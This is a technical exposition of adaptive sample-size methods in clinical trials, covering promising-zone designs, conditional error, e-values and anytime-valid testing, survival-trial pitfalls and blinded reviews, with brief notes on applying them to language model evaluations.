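Statisticians were debating whether adaptive sample sizes waste patients well before Mehta helped develop the promising zone. In 2003, he and Tsiatis proved that the adaptive tests then in use were inefficient, as Bartroff and Lai (2011) recount in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design*. These tests are inefficient because they are not based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under a given benefit and under none. For a fixed number of patients, no test with the same error rate has more power than one based on that ratio, and for normally distributed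 outcomes the ratio gives every patient equal weight. Tsiatis and Mehta extended the argument to trials with interim looks, showing that a group sequential trial can always do at least as well as the adaptive one, though it may need a look at every sample size the adaptive trial could have reached.

Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull then studied practical trials with only a few looks. In 2006 they computed the best possible adaptive designs and found that standard group sequential designs with a well-chosen first stage were nearly as efficient.

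They later examined the schizophrenia example. The planned 442 patients gave 61 per cent power to detect an improvement of 1.6 points on a symptom scale, but the investigators wanted 80 per cent. At the interim look, 208 patients had completed 26 weeks of treatment, and another 208 had enrolled and were still being followed. The promising-zone rule raises power to only 66 per cent, because fewer than one in four such trials would have interim results in the promising zone.

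Jennison gives two simpler designs with the same power as the promising-zone design. One is a fixed trial of 490 patients, and the other is a group sequential trial that stops at the first look if the z-score is at least 2.54 or at most 0.12, and otherwise continues to 514. If the true improvement is 1.6 points, both use about 490 patients on average, while the promising-zone design uses between 495 and 500. This difference of one or two per cent is too small to decide between the designs. But the group sequential design is at a disadvantage here, because when it stops early, the 208 patients who have enrolled and not finished still count towards its sample size. When outcomes arrive quickly, a two-look design with a maximum 5 per cent above the fixed sample size can use about 75 per cent of that fixed size on average.

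Jennison and Turnbull (2015), in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, argue that the promising zone adds patients at the wrong interim results. They found that the greatest gains in power per added patient tend to lie outside the region where the ordinary test stays valid. The 200-patient trial shows the same pattern if the drug's true benefit is the planned 0.4. Doubling the second stage from 100 to 200 patients adds 32 percentage points of conditional power after an interim score of 0.4, 23 points after 1.2 and 12 points after 1.8. If the true benefit is only 0.24, however, the largest gain is about 20 points and comes at a score of about 1.3, inside the zone. Investigators have to decide which benefit they want the trial to detect before they can tell which interim scores make extra patients most useful.

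Jennison and Turnbull's own rule chooses the sample size that maximises

conditional power at the planned benefit − γ · (number of added patients)

where γ is the gain in conditional power that one more patient must bring to be worth enrolling. This leads to moderate increases over a wide range of interim results, in place of large ones in a narrow range. In the schizophrenia trial it matches the power of the promising-zone design with fewer patients on average. The final analysis is the inverse normal rule with preset weights, since the ordinary test would confine the increases to the zone. With these changes, Jennison and Turnbull consider Mehta and Pocock's broad framework valuable.

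Mehta and Pocock had dismissed the earlier efficiency results as having "limited practical value for sponsors of industry trials". They argued mainly that a sponsor who cannot commit to a large trial at the start may be willing to pay for more patients once the early results look good. *Optimal promising zone designs* (Hsiao, Liu and Mehta, 2018) describes a pancreatic cancer trial of this kind. The sponsor could afford to follow patients until 280 had died or seen their disease progress. That would give 92 per cent power if the drug cut the rate of such events by a third, but 67 per cent if it cut the rate by a quarter. Reaching 90 per cent power for the smaller effect would take 500 events, more than the sponsor could commit to at the start. Under a staged plan, the sponsor would make a second payment to extend the trial to as many as 420 events, but only if the extension brought conditional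 power, calculated for the smaller effect, to at least 80 per cent.

Basing the new sample size on a fixed smallest worthwhile effect avoids using the interim estimate twice. Hsiao and colleagues found that their design performed almost identically to Jennison and Turnbull's optimal rule when both had to meet the same minimum conditional power. The sponsor must still be able to pay for the larger trial. Jennison points out that both group sequential and adaptive designs need a commitment to the maximum sample size if the results require it.

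The other defence of adaptive designs is that investigators can't foresee everything when they plan a trial. Bartroff and Lai describe a case that came to the FDA, a group sequential trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks in patients undergoing coronary bypass surgery. At an interim analysis, the reduction in heart attacks was half of what the investigators had assumed, and they proposed raising the maximum sample size. A better plan might have allowed for this, but the trial was already under way, so comparing it with the best possible plan was of little help. Burman and Sonesson argued in 2006 that criticisms of adaptive designs as inefficient can be unconvincing where flexibility matters more than power.

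### Patients who count unequally

Burman and Sonesson also objected that preset weights give early and late patients unequal influence. In their extreme example, the weighted test leads to the conclusion that the true mean is above zero even though the average of all the observations is negative.

The same thing can happen in the drug trial. Suppose the investigators do the interim analysis after 20 of the 200 patients, so the preset weights are √0.1 and √0.9. The interim z-score is −1.0. They then cut the second stage from 180 patients to two, one in each arm, and the drug patient does so much better than the placebo patient that the second-stage z-score is 2.5. The weighted sum is −0.32 + 2.37 = 2.06, so the investigators reject the null hypothesis. Yet over all 22 patients, the average outcome is worse on the drug than on the placebo.

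The error rate is still 0.025. The objection is that the verdict depends heavily on a plan the investigators abandoned, when it should depend on the evidence about the drug.

One remedy is to require the ordinary z-score to exceed 1.96 as well. This can only remove rejections, so it cannot raise the error rate, but it reduces power somewhat. Another is to set a minimum size for the second stage, because most of the trouble comes from drastic cuts. Suppose the second stage of the 200-patient trial grows from 100 patients to 200, whatever the interim result. Compared with a test that weights every patient equally, the preset weights then waste the equivalent of 3 per cent of all the patients. They waste 10 per cent if the second stage grows to 400, and about 65 per cent in the 22-patient trial.

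### Designs optimised in advance

If investigators know beforehand that they will adjust the sample size, they can work out the best rule for doing so. Kunzmann and colleagues compare such a rule with a naive one. They start with a single-arm trial of 79 patients that has 80 per cent power, averaged over the plausible benefits. Under the naive rule, the investigators examine the results after 26 patients, compute the conditional error, and choose the smallest sample size that brings predictive power to 80 per cent. They stop the trial if even 160 patients would not be enough. The average sample size falls to 49.5, but power also falls, to 72.1 per cent, because the rule stops some trials that would have succeeded. The error rate drops to 0.021, so the rule does not use all of the permitted 0.025.

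The optimal two-stage design has 80 per cent overall power, uses the full significance level of 0.025, and needs 56.4 patients on average. Its predictive power falls to about 40 per cent after the weakest interim results that still justify continuing. A fixed target of 80 per cent predictive power is inefficient because the last few points of power require far more patients after poor interim results than after good ones.

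Brannath and colleagues keep the fixed target for conditional power and optimise the conditional error function instead. The second stage needs fewer patients when A is larger, because the bar for significance is lower. The average sample size therefore depends on how the function distributes α over the possible interim results. They compare several functions for a trial with α = 0.05 and 80 per cent power to detect a benefit of 0.2. The second stage is large enough for 80 per cent conditional power at the observed benefit, or at 0.125 if the observed benefit is smaller. The table gives patients per arm, with a fixed-size trial for comparison.

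| Design | Maximum | Average if the benefit is 0.2 | Average if there is no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Inverse normal rule, equal weights | 1,393 | 393 | 475 |
| Inverse normal rule, weights √⅓ and √⅔ | 1,203 | 415 | 524 |
| Function optimised for a benefit of 0.2 | 1,148 | 383 | 444 |
| Function optimised without assuming a benefit | 831 | 393 | 412 |

Optimising the function barely changes the average sample size for a benefit of 0.2, but it cuts the maximum sample size by up to 40 per cent. All four adaptive designs use more patients on average than the fixed trial that has the same power at 0.2. The extra patients go largely to trials with a small observed benefit, where they help to detect drugs that work less well than planned. An investigator with no interest in benefits below 0.2 would be recruiting extra patients for power that isn't useful.

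Adaptive designs compare better with a common alternative, a pilot study followed by a separate confirmatory trial. Brannath and colleagues considered a pilot with 104 patients per arm whose results set the size of the main trial. If the pilot counts as the first stage of an adaptive trial, its results also contribute to the final test. For a true benefit of 0.2, the average size of the second stage falls from 411 to 378 per arm, and power rises from 74 to 78 per cent. The second stage never needs a stricter significance level than the 0.05 used in a separate trial, because the investigators agree to stop if the pilot's p-value is above 0.9. Using a constant level of 0.05 over the other nine-tenths of pilot results takes up only 0.045 of the permitted error, and the remaining 0.005 allows a less strict level after good pilot results.

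Optimisation improves some trial designs only slightly. *A Practical Guide to Optimal Adaptive Two‐Stage Designs for Various Endpoint Types* (Bruder, Meis and colleagues, 2026) reworked the design of BrainSTEADy, a trial of brain-scan feedback for borderline personality disorder. The original design used Bauer and Köhne's combination test with 41 patients per arm in each stage. The optimal design reduced the average sample size from 55.96 to 55.56 per arm and raised the maximum from 82 to 89.

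An optimal design already includes the best response to every interim result, so the trial's own data are never a reason to depart from it. Kunzmann and colleagues would therefore reserve unplanned changes for outside evidence, such as another study's results, or for a change in the trial's aims or the timing of the interim look. They offer two ways to recalculate the sample size when outside evidence changes the benefit that investigators expect. Both stay within the conditional error, and both keep the original plan if the evidence and the timing have not changed. The first restores the predictive power that the original plan had at that interim result, which can require a very large increase in sample size if the new evidence is discouraging. The second keeps the original trade-off between sample size and predictive power. It adds some patients when the outlook is slightly worse than before,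 and cuts the sample size when the outlook is so poor that more patients would be unlikely to make the trial succeed.

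## Testing with e-values when no final sample size is fixed

The conditional error method starts from a complete plan or a combination rule, and AI developers often have neither. For example, a developer might keep adding questions to an evaluation until the result looks clear, without planning the number of questions in advance. With e-values, the developer can test a hypothesis without ever fixing a final sample size.

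An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) dates the name to about 2020, though statisticians had used such statistics for most of a century. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value can reach 40 at most one time in 40, because it is never negative and reaching 40 more often would push its average above 1. A test that rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/α therefore has a Type I error rate of at most α. The threshold is 40 for α = 0.025 and 20 for α = 0.05.

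### The running product

When data arrive in batches, investigators can compute an e-value from each batch and multiply the results together:

M_t = e₁ · e₂ · … · e_t

The investigators reject the null hypothesis as soon as M_t reaches 1/α. Under the null hypothesis, each new e-value must average at most 1, given everything known before its batch arrived. The test is then anytime-valid, which means that it keeps its error guarantee even if the investigators look after every batch, continue for as long as they like, and use the data to decide when to stop.

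The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939:

P₀(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why it holds, suppose the investigators stop as soon as the product reaches 1/α. Under the null hypothesis, multiplying by another e-value never raises the expected product, so the product still averages at most 1 when they stop. Every study that reached the threshold has a product of at least 1/α, so the average would exceed 1 if more than a fraction α of studies reached it. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes the product as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the drug. If the drug does not work, no betting system makes money on average, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of turning one dollar into 40.

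The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio. Suppose patients join a trial in pairs, one on the drug and one on the placebo, and the investigators record only which of the two does better. If the treatments are equally good, the drug patient does better in half of the pairs. The investigators hope for 60 per cent, which is close to what a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations would produce. The likelihood ratio for one pair is the probability of its result at 60 per cent divided by the probability at 50 per cent:

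drug patient does better: 0.6/0.5 = 1.2

placebo patient does better: 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

Under the null hypothesis, the factors for a win and a loss average ½ · 1.2 + ½ · 0.8 = 1, so each pair's factor is an e-value. Two wins and a loss for the drug give 1.2 · 1.2 · 0.8 = 1.15. Seven wins in ten pairs give 1.83. After 100 pairs, 60 wins give 7.5, 64 give 38 and 65 give 57, so the drug needs 65 wins to pass the threshold of 40. An ordinary test planned for exactly 100 pairs needs 61. The e-value test needs four more because it also allows rejection after any earlier pair and lets the trial continue past the hundredth.

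The investigators chose the figure of 60 per cent, and a poor choice reduces power without raising the error rate. If the drug patient really does better in 53 per cent of pairs, the product tends to shrink towards zero even though the drug works, because one win does not make up for one loss. The product tends to grow only if the drug patient does better in more than 55 per cent of pairs. Sokolova and Sokolov therefore recommend checking power by simulation. Investigators may also adjust the factors as they learn, as long as they set the factors for each pair before seeing its result. Otherwise, they could count every win as 1.2 and every loss as 1. The product would then never fall, and 21 wins would bring it above 40 even if the drug did nothing.

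When used properly, e-values give strong protection against the false positives that repeated looks cause. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with 100 interim looks and no true effect. Stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies. Their e-value procedure produced them in 2.2 per cent, below the permitted 5 per cent.

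Investigators can also use e-values to find which sizes of benefit remain plausible. For each possible benefit, they keep a separate running product to test whether it is the true one, and they discard that benefit once its product reaches 1/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that they can update after every patient. The probability that it ever excludes the true benefit is at most α. A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, which is valid only at one planned look. In the 200-patient trial, the ordinary 95 per cent interval after an interim score of 1.2 runs from −0.15 to 0.63. One standard confidence sequence, which averages the likelihood ratio over a normal spread of benefits with a standard deviation of 0.4, runs from −0.38 to 0.86.

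### From conditional errors to e-values and back

Brannath and Fischer showed in June 2026 that conditional errors and e-values are two ways of writing the same tests. Take a two-stage design with conditional error A, and let ψ be its final decision, which is 1 if it rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it does not. Then

e₁ = A/α and e₂ = ψ/A

Under the null hypothesis, A averages at most α, so e₁ averages at most 1. Given the interim result, the second-stage test rejects with probability at most A, so e₂ also averages at most 1. Their product is ψ/α, which equals 1/α if the design rejects and 0 otherwise. After an interim score of 1.2 in the 200-patient trial, A is 0.058 and e₁ is 2.3. If the new patients' score exceeds 1.572, e₂ is 17.2 and the product is 40. Otherwise both are 0.

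The translation back is

A_t = min(αM_t, 1)

If the running product of the e-values is M, investigators can test the next data at significance level αM. For example, if M = 4 and α = 0.025, that level is 0.10.

The table compares the planned z-test with a likelihood ratio for a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. After n patients with a z-score of z, this ratio is exp(0.2·√n·z − 0.02·n).

| Patients so far | z-score | Conditional error of the planned z-test | The same as an e-value | Likelihood ratio | Significance level it allows for new data |
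|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.058 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.220 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 0.185 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.511 | 20 | 37 | 0.915 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1 (reject) | 40 | 5.2 | 0.131 |

The two methods give similar values for moderate scores at the halfway point, but very different ones at the planned end. With a final score of 1.9, the z-test leaves no error rate for further testing, while the likelihood ratio is still 4.0. Investigators who had used the likelihood ratio from the start could keep enrolling until the data from new patients multiplied it by ten, which would take about 120 patients on average if the benefit is 0.4. Or they could run one last z-test on a fixed number of new patients at a level of 0.099. However, a final score of 2.0 is enough for the z-test, while the likelihood ratio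 would require a score of 2.72.

### Using all of α or keeping options open

Brannath and Fischer attribute this difference to the two groups' goals. Designers of adaptive trials try to make the error rate exactly α, because any unused part of it is lost power. Users of e-values want to continue at will and choose the significance level later. Neither group can have all of these properties, because a product that ends between 0 and 1/α, or jumps above 1/α, leaves part of α unused.

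de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, worked out exactly how much. For a likelihood ratio and a threshold b,

1 = b · P₀(product reaches b by observation N) + overshoot + remainder

The overshoot is the average amount by which the product jumps past b, and the remainder is the average value held by studies that have not reached b. In their example, a coin lands heads 50 per cent of the time under the null hypothesis and 60 per cent under the alternative, with b = 20 and N = 150. The three terms are 0.589, 0.050 and 0.361. The first is b times the error rate, so the error rate is 0.589/20, or 0.0295, below the α of 0.05. The remainder also equals the probability of not detecting a true effect by toss 150, so power is 64 per cent.

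If the experimenters promise to stop at 150 tosses, they can lower the threshold to 13.15. That raises the error rate to 0.0499 and power to 71 per cent, but tossing the coin any further could break the guarantee. In *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, Baas (2026) also sets a maximum sample size, for single-arm trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and computes the best bet at each point, either to maximise power or to minimise the expected number of patients.

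With e-values, investigators can choose the significance level after seeing the result. If the running product ends at 25, for example, they cannot reject at 0.025 but may report a rejection at 0.05. The guarantee is unusual. If a false rejection at level α scores 1/α (20 at 0.05, 100 at 0.01) and no rejection scores 0, the average score under the null hypothesis is at most 1, however the investigators chose the level. This helps a researcher who wants to report the strength of the evidence, but not a sponsor whose regulator insists on 0.025.

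Ordinary p-values do not convert well into e-values. Taking the reciprocal turns an e-value into a valid p-value, but this does not work in the other direction, because the reciprocal of a p-value has an infinite average under the null hypothesis. A valid conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5. A single p-value would have to be about 0.00016 or smaller to give an e-value of 40.

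### What is free in "anytime validity is free"

Some statisticians think anytime validity unavoidably reduces power. Koning and van Meer compared three tests of whether a mean is above zero, with 100 observations and a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. The ordinary z-test had 91 per cent power, which corresponds to a one-sided level of 0.05. A sequential likelihood-ratio test given the true mean had 79 per cent power, and one that estimated the mean as it went along had 47 per cent. In the 200-patient trial, with α = 0.025 and a benefit of 0.4, the z-test has 81 per cent power and a likelihood-ratio test given the true benefit has about 65 per cent.

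Koning and van Meer then proved that this loss is avoidable. Any valid test of N observations can be turned into an anytime-valid one whose value after n observations is the original test's conditional error. After N observations this value equals the original test's decision, so the power at that point is the same 91 per cent.

Without losing power, the induced z-test gives investigators only the freedom that Müller and Schäfer's principle already gave them, to stop at any moment and redesign the rest of the study. It can't reject early, because it stays below 1 until the last observation. The likelihood-ratio test gives up 12 points of power but can reject at any time. In the drug trial, if the benefit is 0.4 and the investigators look after every pair, the likelihood ratio reaches 40 after about 190 patients on average. With no limit on enrolment it is certain to reach 40 eventually, while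 the 200-patient z-test misses the benefit 19 per cent of the time.

Continuing past N also involves a tradeoff, because the induced test has reached 0 or 1 by then. Koning and van Meer give this as a reason not to recommend such tests to everyone. The method also requires a known N and a known null distribution. If the null hypothesis covers several distributions, investigators must track a separate value for each and use the smallest.

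They also show that the induced z-test, divided by α, approaches the likelihood ratio as N grows and α shrinks at a matching rate. With 100 observations, a mean of 0.5 and a level of about four in a million, the two are already nearly equal. Someone who monitors a likelihood ratio is therefore in effect planning a very large study with a very strict threshold. That plan is reasonable if nobody knows when the study will end, but poor if it will certainly end at 200 patients.

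### Where to start

Investigators should start from a fixed plan if they can name a sample size they expect to reach, have settled the significance level, and know the test statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis. The conditional error then lets them change the plan if something unexpected happens. If they also want to be able to reject the null hypothesis early at known times, they should use a group sequential plan. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial of up to 200 patients per arm, with response rates of 30 and 45 per cent and 20 equally spaced looks. The group sequential test had 86.1 per cent power, compared with 72.3 per cent for the e-value test, but the e-value test had more power under continuous monitoring.

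E-values are the better starting point if nobody can name a maximum sample size, if people will look at the results often and without a schedule, or if another team may add data later. Many language model evaluations meet at least one of these conditions.

Investigators can switch from one method to the other and carry their evidence over. Suppose that after the interim score of 1.2 they no longer want a fixed end to the drug trial. If they switch before the planned end, they can keep the e-value of 2.3 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio from new patients alone. They reject the null hypothesis once that ratio reaches 17.2, which takes about 150 new patients on average if the benefit is 0.4.

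Both methods require a null hypothesis that stays the same, an analysis chosen before each batch arrives, and a p-value or e-value that is valid given the earlier data. E-values therefore do not change the unit of replication. If a developer collects more answers to the same 500 questions and multiplies the e-values as if the questions were new, the product can grow without limit when one model happens to suit those questions, even if the two models are equally good across the whole pool.

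## Where the guarantee breaks in clinical trials

In the 200-patient trial, every early patient had an outcome by the interim look, so the second stage could consist entirely of new patients. In many trials, however, doctors may still be following patients who enrolled months before the look, and what they already know about those patients can help predict their later results. The second-stage p-value is then no longer valid given everything known at the interim.

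### Patients who belong to both stages

The problem is worst in survival trials, which measure how long patients live or how long they go without some other event, such as a relapse. These trials usually use the log-rank test. At each death, the statistician scores 1 if the patient was in the control arm and 0 if not, subtracts the control arm's share of the patients still at risk, and adds the result to a running total. A high total means that more control patients died than expected by chance. The amount of evidence depends on the number of deaths, so investigators plan for a certain number and wait until it is reached.

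In 2001 Schäfer and Müller extended their method to survival trials by treating all deaths after the interim look as the second stage. In a large trial of a treatment that does nothing, the score from those deaths is independent of the interim score. But some of these deaths occur among patients who had enrolled before the look, and Peter Bauer and Martin Posch warned in a 2004 letter that investigators may have other data on those patients. In a cancer trial, for example, scans show whose disease has progressed. *Surrogate-powered Causal Inference with Censored Outcomes* (2026) notes that progression can strongly change a patient's predicted survival.

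Suppose the interim score is 1.2 halfway to the planned number of deaths. The conditional error is 0.058, and the later deaths must give a score above 1.572. Half of them will come from patients already in the trial, and in the extreme case the scans predict those patients' score perfectly. If the prediction is +1.0, the new patients need a score of only 1.223, and the chance of a false rejection is 0.111. If it is −1.0, they need 3.223, and the chance is 0.0006. Over all possible predictions the average is still 0.058, so investigators who ignore the scans do no harm. After bad scans, however, they could enlarge the trial until the early patients account for only a tenth of the later deaths, which raises the chance from 0.0006 to 0.023. If they also leave the plan alone after good scans, the average goes above 0.058. (A training run that continues past an interim look overlaps both stages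 in the same way.)

Some predictive information is harmless. In *An Issue in Controlling the Type I Error Rate with Adaptive Designs*, Rogers (2010) worried that knowing patients' enrolment dates could raise the error rate. After an acute illness, the risk of death is high at first and then falls, so these dates help predict when the remaining patients will die. But randomisation spreads early and late joiners evenly between the arms, so the dates do not obviously help predict which arm will do better. Rogers simulated various enrolment patterns and risks and found no increase in the error rate, though he could not prove that an increase was impossible. He advised trialists to check their own designs by simulation.

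The simplest remedy is to base the decision only on the interim log-rank result, as the VALOR trial of a leukaemia drug did. Its sponsor could not afford the 500 or more events needed to confirm a smaller but still worthwhile effect, so it began with a target of 375 and a written rule for enlarging the trial. After 173 events the result was promising, and the target rose to 562. Magirr, Jaki and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials*, point out that the analysis was valid because the new target depended only on the interim effect on survival. If it had also depended on disease progression, the error rate could have been higher. The drawback of this remedy is that investigators must ignore data on living patients, which may include the best reasons for changing the trial.

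If the investigators want to use those data, they can assign each patient to one stage only. The first-stage p-value then covers everyone who enrolled before the look, including those who die after it, and the second-stage p-value covers only people who enrolled afterwards. Nothing the investigators know about the early patients can predict the second p-value. They can calculate the first p-value after the look, provided nobody wants to reject the null hypothesis at the look itself. If every outcome takes a fixed time, say four months, they wait for it. In a survival trial they can't wait for every early patient to die, so they need a cut-off date for the first stage. They must decide before the trial starts how to set that date, because otherwise they could pick one when the early patients' results happened to look good.

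In 2011, Jenkins, Stone and Jennison proposed setting the cut-off at a fixed number of first-stage deaths. Irle and Schäfer (2012), in *Interim Design Modifications in Time-to-Event Studies*, set it at the point when the original trial would have reached its planned number of deaths. Their method lets investigators look at the interim data at any time, and if they change nothing, the trial ends with its original test. But they can't change recruitment before the cut-off, because nobody could then tell when the original trial would have reached that number. According to Magirr and colleagues, Irle and Schäfer's own example breaks this condition by speeding up recruitment.

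Magirr and colleagues show that both methods amount to an inverse normal rule, and that both ignore any deaths among early patients after the cut-off. Their example is a trial of chemotherapy with and without radiotherapy, planned for 248 deaths. It recruits 50 patients a month for 18 months, with an interim look after eight months. About 169 of the 248 deaths should occur among the early patients. If the trial runs to its limit of 30 months, about 264 early patients will have died, and the test ignores the additional 95 deaths. Investigators who extend a trial by 100 deaths may therefore gain much less evidence than they expect. The test also gives more weight to early deaths, which is a drawback if a treatment's benefit appears late. Regulators usually find it unacceptable to leave out patients' event times.

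Calculating the first-stage score at the trial's actual end would include the missing deaths, but it can break the error-rate guarantee because the investigators chose that end after seeing interim data on the same patients. In the worst case, they can foresee when the weighted sum of the two stages' scores will peak, and they end the trial then. Magirr and colleagues calculated the error rate in this case for a nominal rate of 0.025. It depends on w₁, the weight of the early patients' score, and on the proportion of these patients' deaths up to the latest possible end of the trial that have occurred by the cut-off.

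| Weight w₁ | 10% of deaths by the cut-off | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

When few deaths have occurred by the cut-off, more time remains to find a high peak. In the chemotherapy example, the worst case is 0.060 with fast recruitment and 0.044 with slow recruitment (eight patients a month and a look after 23 months). Nobody could predict the peak exactly, so these figures are upper limits.

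Investigators can make the test safe again by raising the threshold from 1.96 until the error rate is 0.025 even in this worst case. They may then use all the interim data and count every death, but the higher threshold reduces power. If recruitment is slow, the extra deaths raise the expected score by less than the threshold rises, even if the treatment works as well as planned. If recruitment is fast, a long extension can give a net gain in power at the planned effect. But investigators would usually need a long extension only if the effect were smaller than planned, and at two-thirds of the planned effect or less, the threshold again rises by more than the expected score. So investigators who must see all the data at the interim will usually do better to accept that the test discards some deaths.

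### Unknown variances

A nuisance parameter is a quantity that investigators do not want to test but need to know to calculate a test's error rate. The most common one is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The conditional error of a t-test depends on the true standard deviation, which determines how much the new patients' averages will vary and how large the final estimate of the standard deviation is likely to be. *Adaptive dose-response studies to establish proof-of-concept in learning-phase clinical trials* (2021) shows this dependence for trials of several doses.

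In a large trial, error in the interim estimate of the standard deviation hardly matters. If the 200-patient trial ends with a t-test and the interim score is 1.2, the conditional error is about 0.054 if the true standard deviation is 10 per cent below the interim estimate, and about 0.059 if it is 10 per cent above. In a small trial, the interim estimate may be much further from the true value.

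A similar problem arises when investigators re-estimate only the variance at the interim, use it to choose a new sample size and finish with the usual t-test. Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues found in *Internal pilot studies I* that this can raise the error rate. If the early patients happen to vary little, the new sample size is small, so the low variance estimate strongly influences the final test and makes the t-score too big. Lancaster University's course notes, *Sample size reassessment*, reproduce figures that Kieser and Friede published in 2000. For a nominal error rate of 0.025, the maximum is 0.034 with a first stage of 10 patients, 0.028 with 30 and 0.0255 with 180. Testing at a stricter level, 0.0178 for 10 patients and 0.0245 for 180, removes the excess. The level therefore barely has to change unless the first stage is very small.

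Exact solutions exist for larger changes of plan. Timmesfeld, Schäfer and Müller, in *Design Extensions of Experiments with Normally Distributed Outcome and Unknown Variance*, propose a way to extend a t-test trial at any time without a preset rule or approximate distributions. If nothing changes, the trial keeps its planned t-test. When no new test matches the original conditional error at every possible value of the unknown parameter, Gutjahr uses a computer to search all the tests whose conditional error never exceeds the original. The search selects the test that uses the most of the original conditional error on average, with more weight on parameter values that the interim data make plausible.

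The conditional error rate method gets harder to apply as the null hypothesis becomes vaguer. Brannath and Fischer note that each distribution the null hypothesis allows may need its own conditional error and test, and every test must reject before the null hypothesis can be rejected. This is manageable when one number is unknown, but much less so when the outcomes could follow almost any distribution. E-values can require less knowledge. In universal inference, for example, investigators use earlier data to choose a plausible alternative, then divide the likelihood of the new data under that alternative by the highest likelihood possible under the null hypothesis. Using the highest likelihood makes the e-value smaller.

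### Blinded reviews that reveal the effect

Investigators can avoid many of these complications by not looking at the treatment effect. A blinded review of the outcomes' spread, like the one in the CARISA trial, is safe in most settings, although it slightly raises the error rate in small non-inferiority trials, which test whether a drug is not much worse than another. Żebrowska and colleagues warn, however, that a second outcome can reveal who is taking the drug.

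Their example resembles a real trial of fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug that lowers the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The average count is about 1.8 billion per litre on placebo and 0.55 billion on the drug, with a standard deviation of 0.31 billion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient is on the drug is

q = f_drug / (f_drug + f_placebo)

where f_drug and f_placebo are the likelihoods of the patient's count under each treatment. A count of 1.0 billion gives a probability of 91 per cent, and 0.8 billion gives 99 per cent. Someone with blinded data can then estimate the drug's effect on relapses, the main outcome, by counting each patient towards one arm or the other according to q. Żebrowska and colleagues found that this estimate had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the real, unblinded one. When they used total white cell counts, which separate the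 groups less clearly, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.96, depending on how closely the counts tracked relapses.

They then worked out the worst case for an 800-patient trial with an interim look after 400 patients. With no limit on the new sample size, the error rate could reach 0.054 to 0.059 with lymphocyte counts and 0.041 to 0.054 with total white cell counts. If the second stage had to contain between 200 and 1,600 patients, the maximum was about 0.036 with lymphocyte counts and 0.035 with total white cell counts. Small randomisation blocks make the problem worse. In a block of two, one patient gets the drug and the other the placebo, so a good guess about one is also a good guess about the other.

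Hiding individual results is not enough to prevent this, because summary figures can also reveal the treatment effect (Posch and Proschan, 2012, *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*). For example, the correlation across all patients between the main outcome and the level of the drug in the blood indicates whether patients who took the drug did better. Overall adherence to treatment can also be informative, because patients on the drug and on the placebo may stop for different reasons.

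A good scientific reason for the change does not protect the error rate either. If investigators look for a reason only when the blinded data make a larger trial attractive, they will enlarge the trial only in those cases, even if each reason is sound. Nobody can calculate the true error rate afterwards, because it depends on what the investigators would have done if the data had been different.

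A binding formula based only on the spread of the main outcome avoids the problem, but then the investigators can't respond to anything unexpected. They can keep that freedom by using a combination test or the conditional error. A statistician can calculate either one after the trial has ended, so nobody has to break the blind at the interim. Either method can slightly reduce the trial's power.

Posch and Proschan consider another remedy, a permutation test, for unplanned changes of outcome or analysis. The statistician keeps every patient's results fixed, reassigns the treatment labels in every way the randomisation allowed, and checks how often the difference between arms is at least as large as the one observed. The test stays valid if the treatment has no effect on anything the investigators saw, because the labels are then independent of the data behind their decision. If the investigators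 also know how many patients each arm had at the time of the change, the statistician must keep those numbers fixed too. In an extreme case, the first three patients all have heart attacks and the investigators know that all three were in the control arm, so they have in effect seen unblinded results.

However, the permutation test's null hypothesis is that the drug affects none of the variables the investigator examined. Posch and Proschan imagine an unscrupulous investigator who looks at deaths, serious AIDS events and the level of the drug in patients' blood. The drug level reveals who is on the drug, and the investigator picks whichever of the other two looks better. A significant permutation test then shows only that the drug affects at least one of the three, which was already known because taking the drug changes its level in the blood.

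### A changed hypothesis

The same difficulty can arise openly when investigators change the main outcome at the interim. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure but has no effect on survival. In the first 100 patients the blood pressure score is 2.8, so the conditional error is 0.511. The investigators switch to survival for the next 100 patients and test it at that level. The survival score now has to exceed only −0.03, which happens 51 per cent of the time by chance. Rejecting the joint null hypothesis, that the drug improves neither outcome, is correct here, but it would be a mistake to read the result as evidence about survival.

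To support a claim about survival alone, the investigators need a separate test of survival in the new patients at the 0.025 level, with a critical value of 1.96. The blood pressure results no longer count toward the claim, so the second stage needs as many patients as a new trial would. If the investigators also want to claim an effect on blood pressure, they can use closed testing, which permits either claim only if the joint null hypothesis is also rejected.

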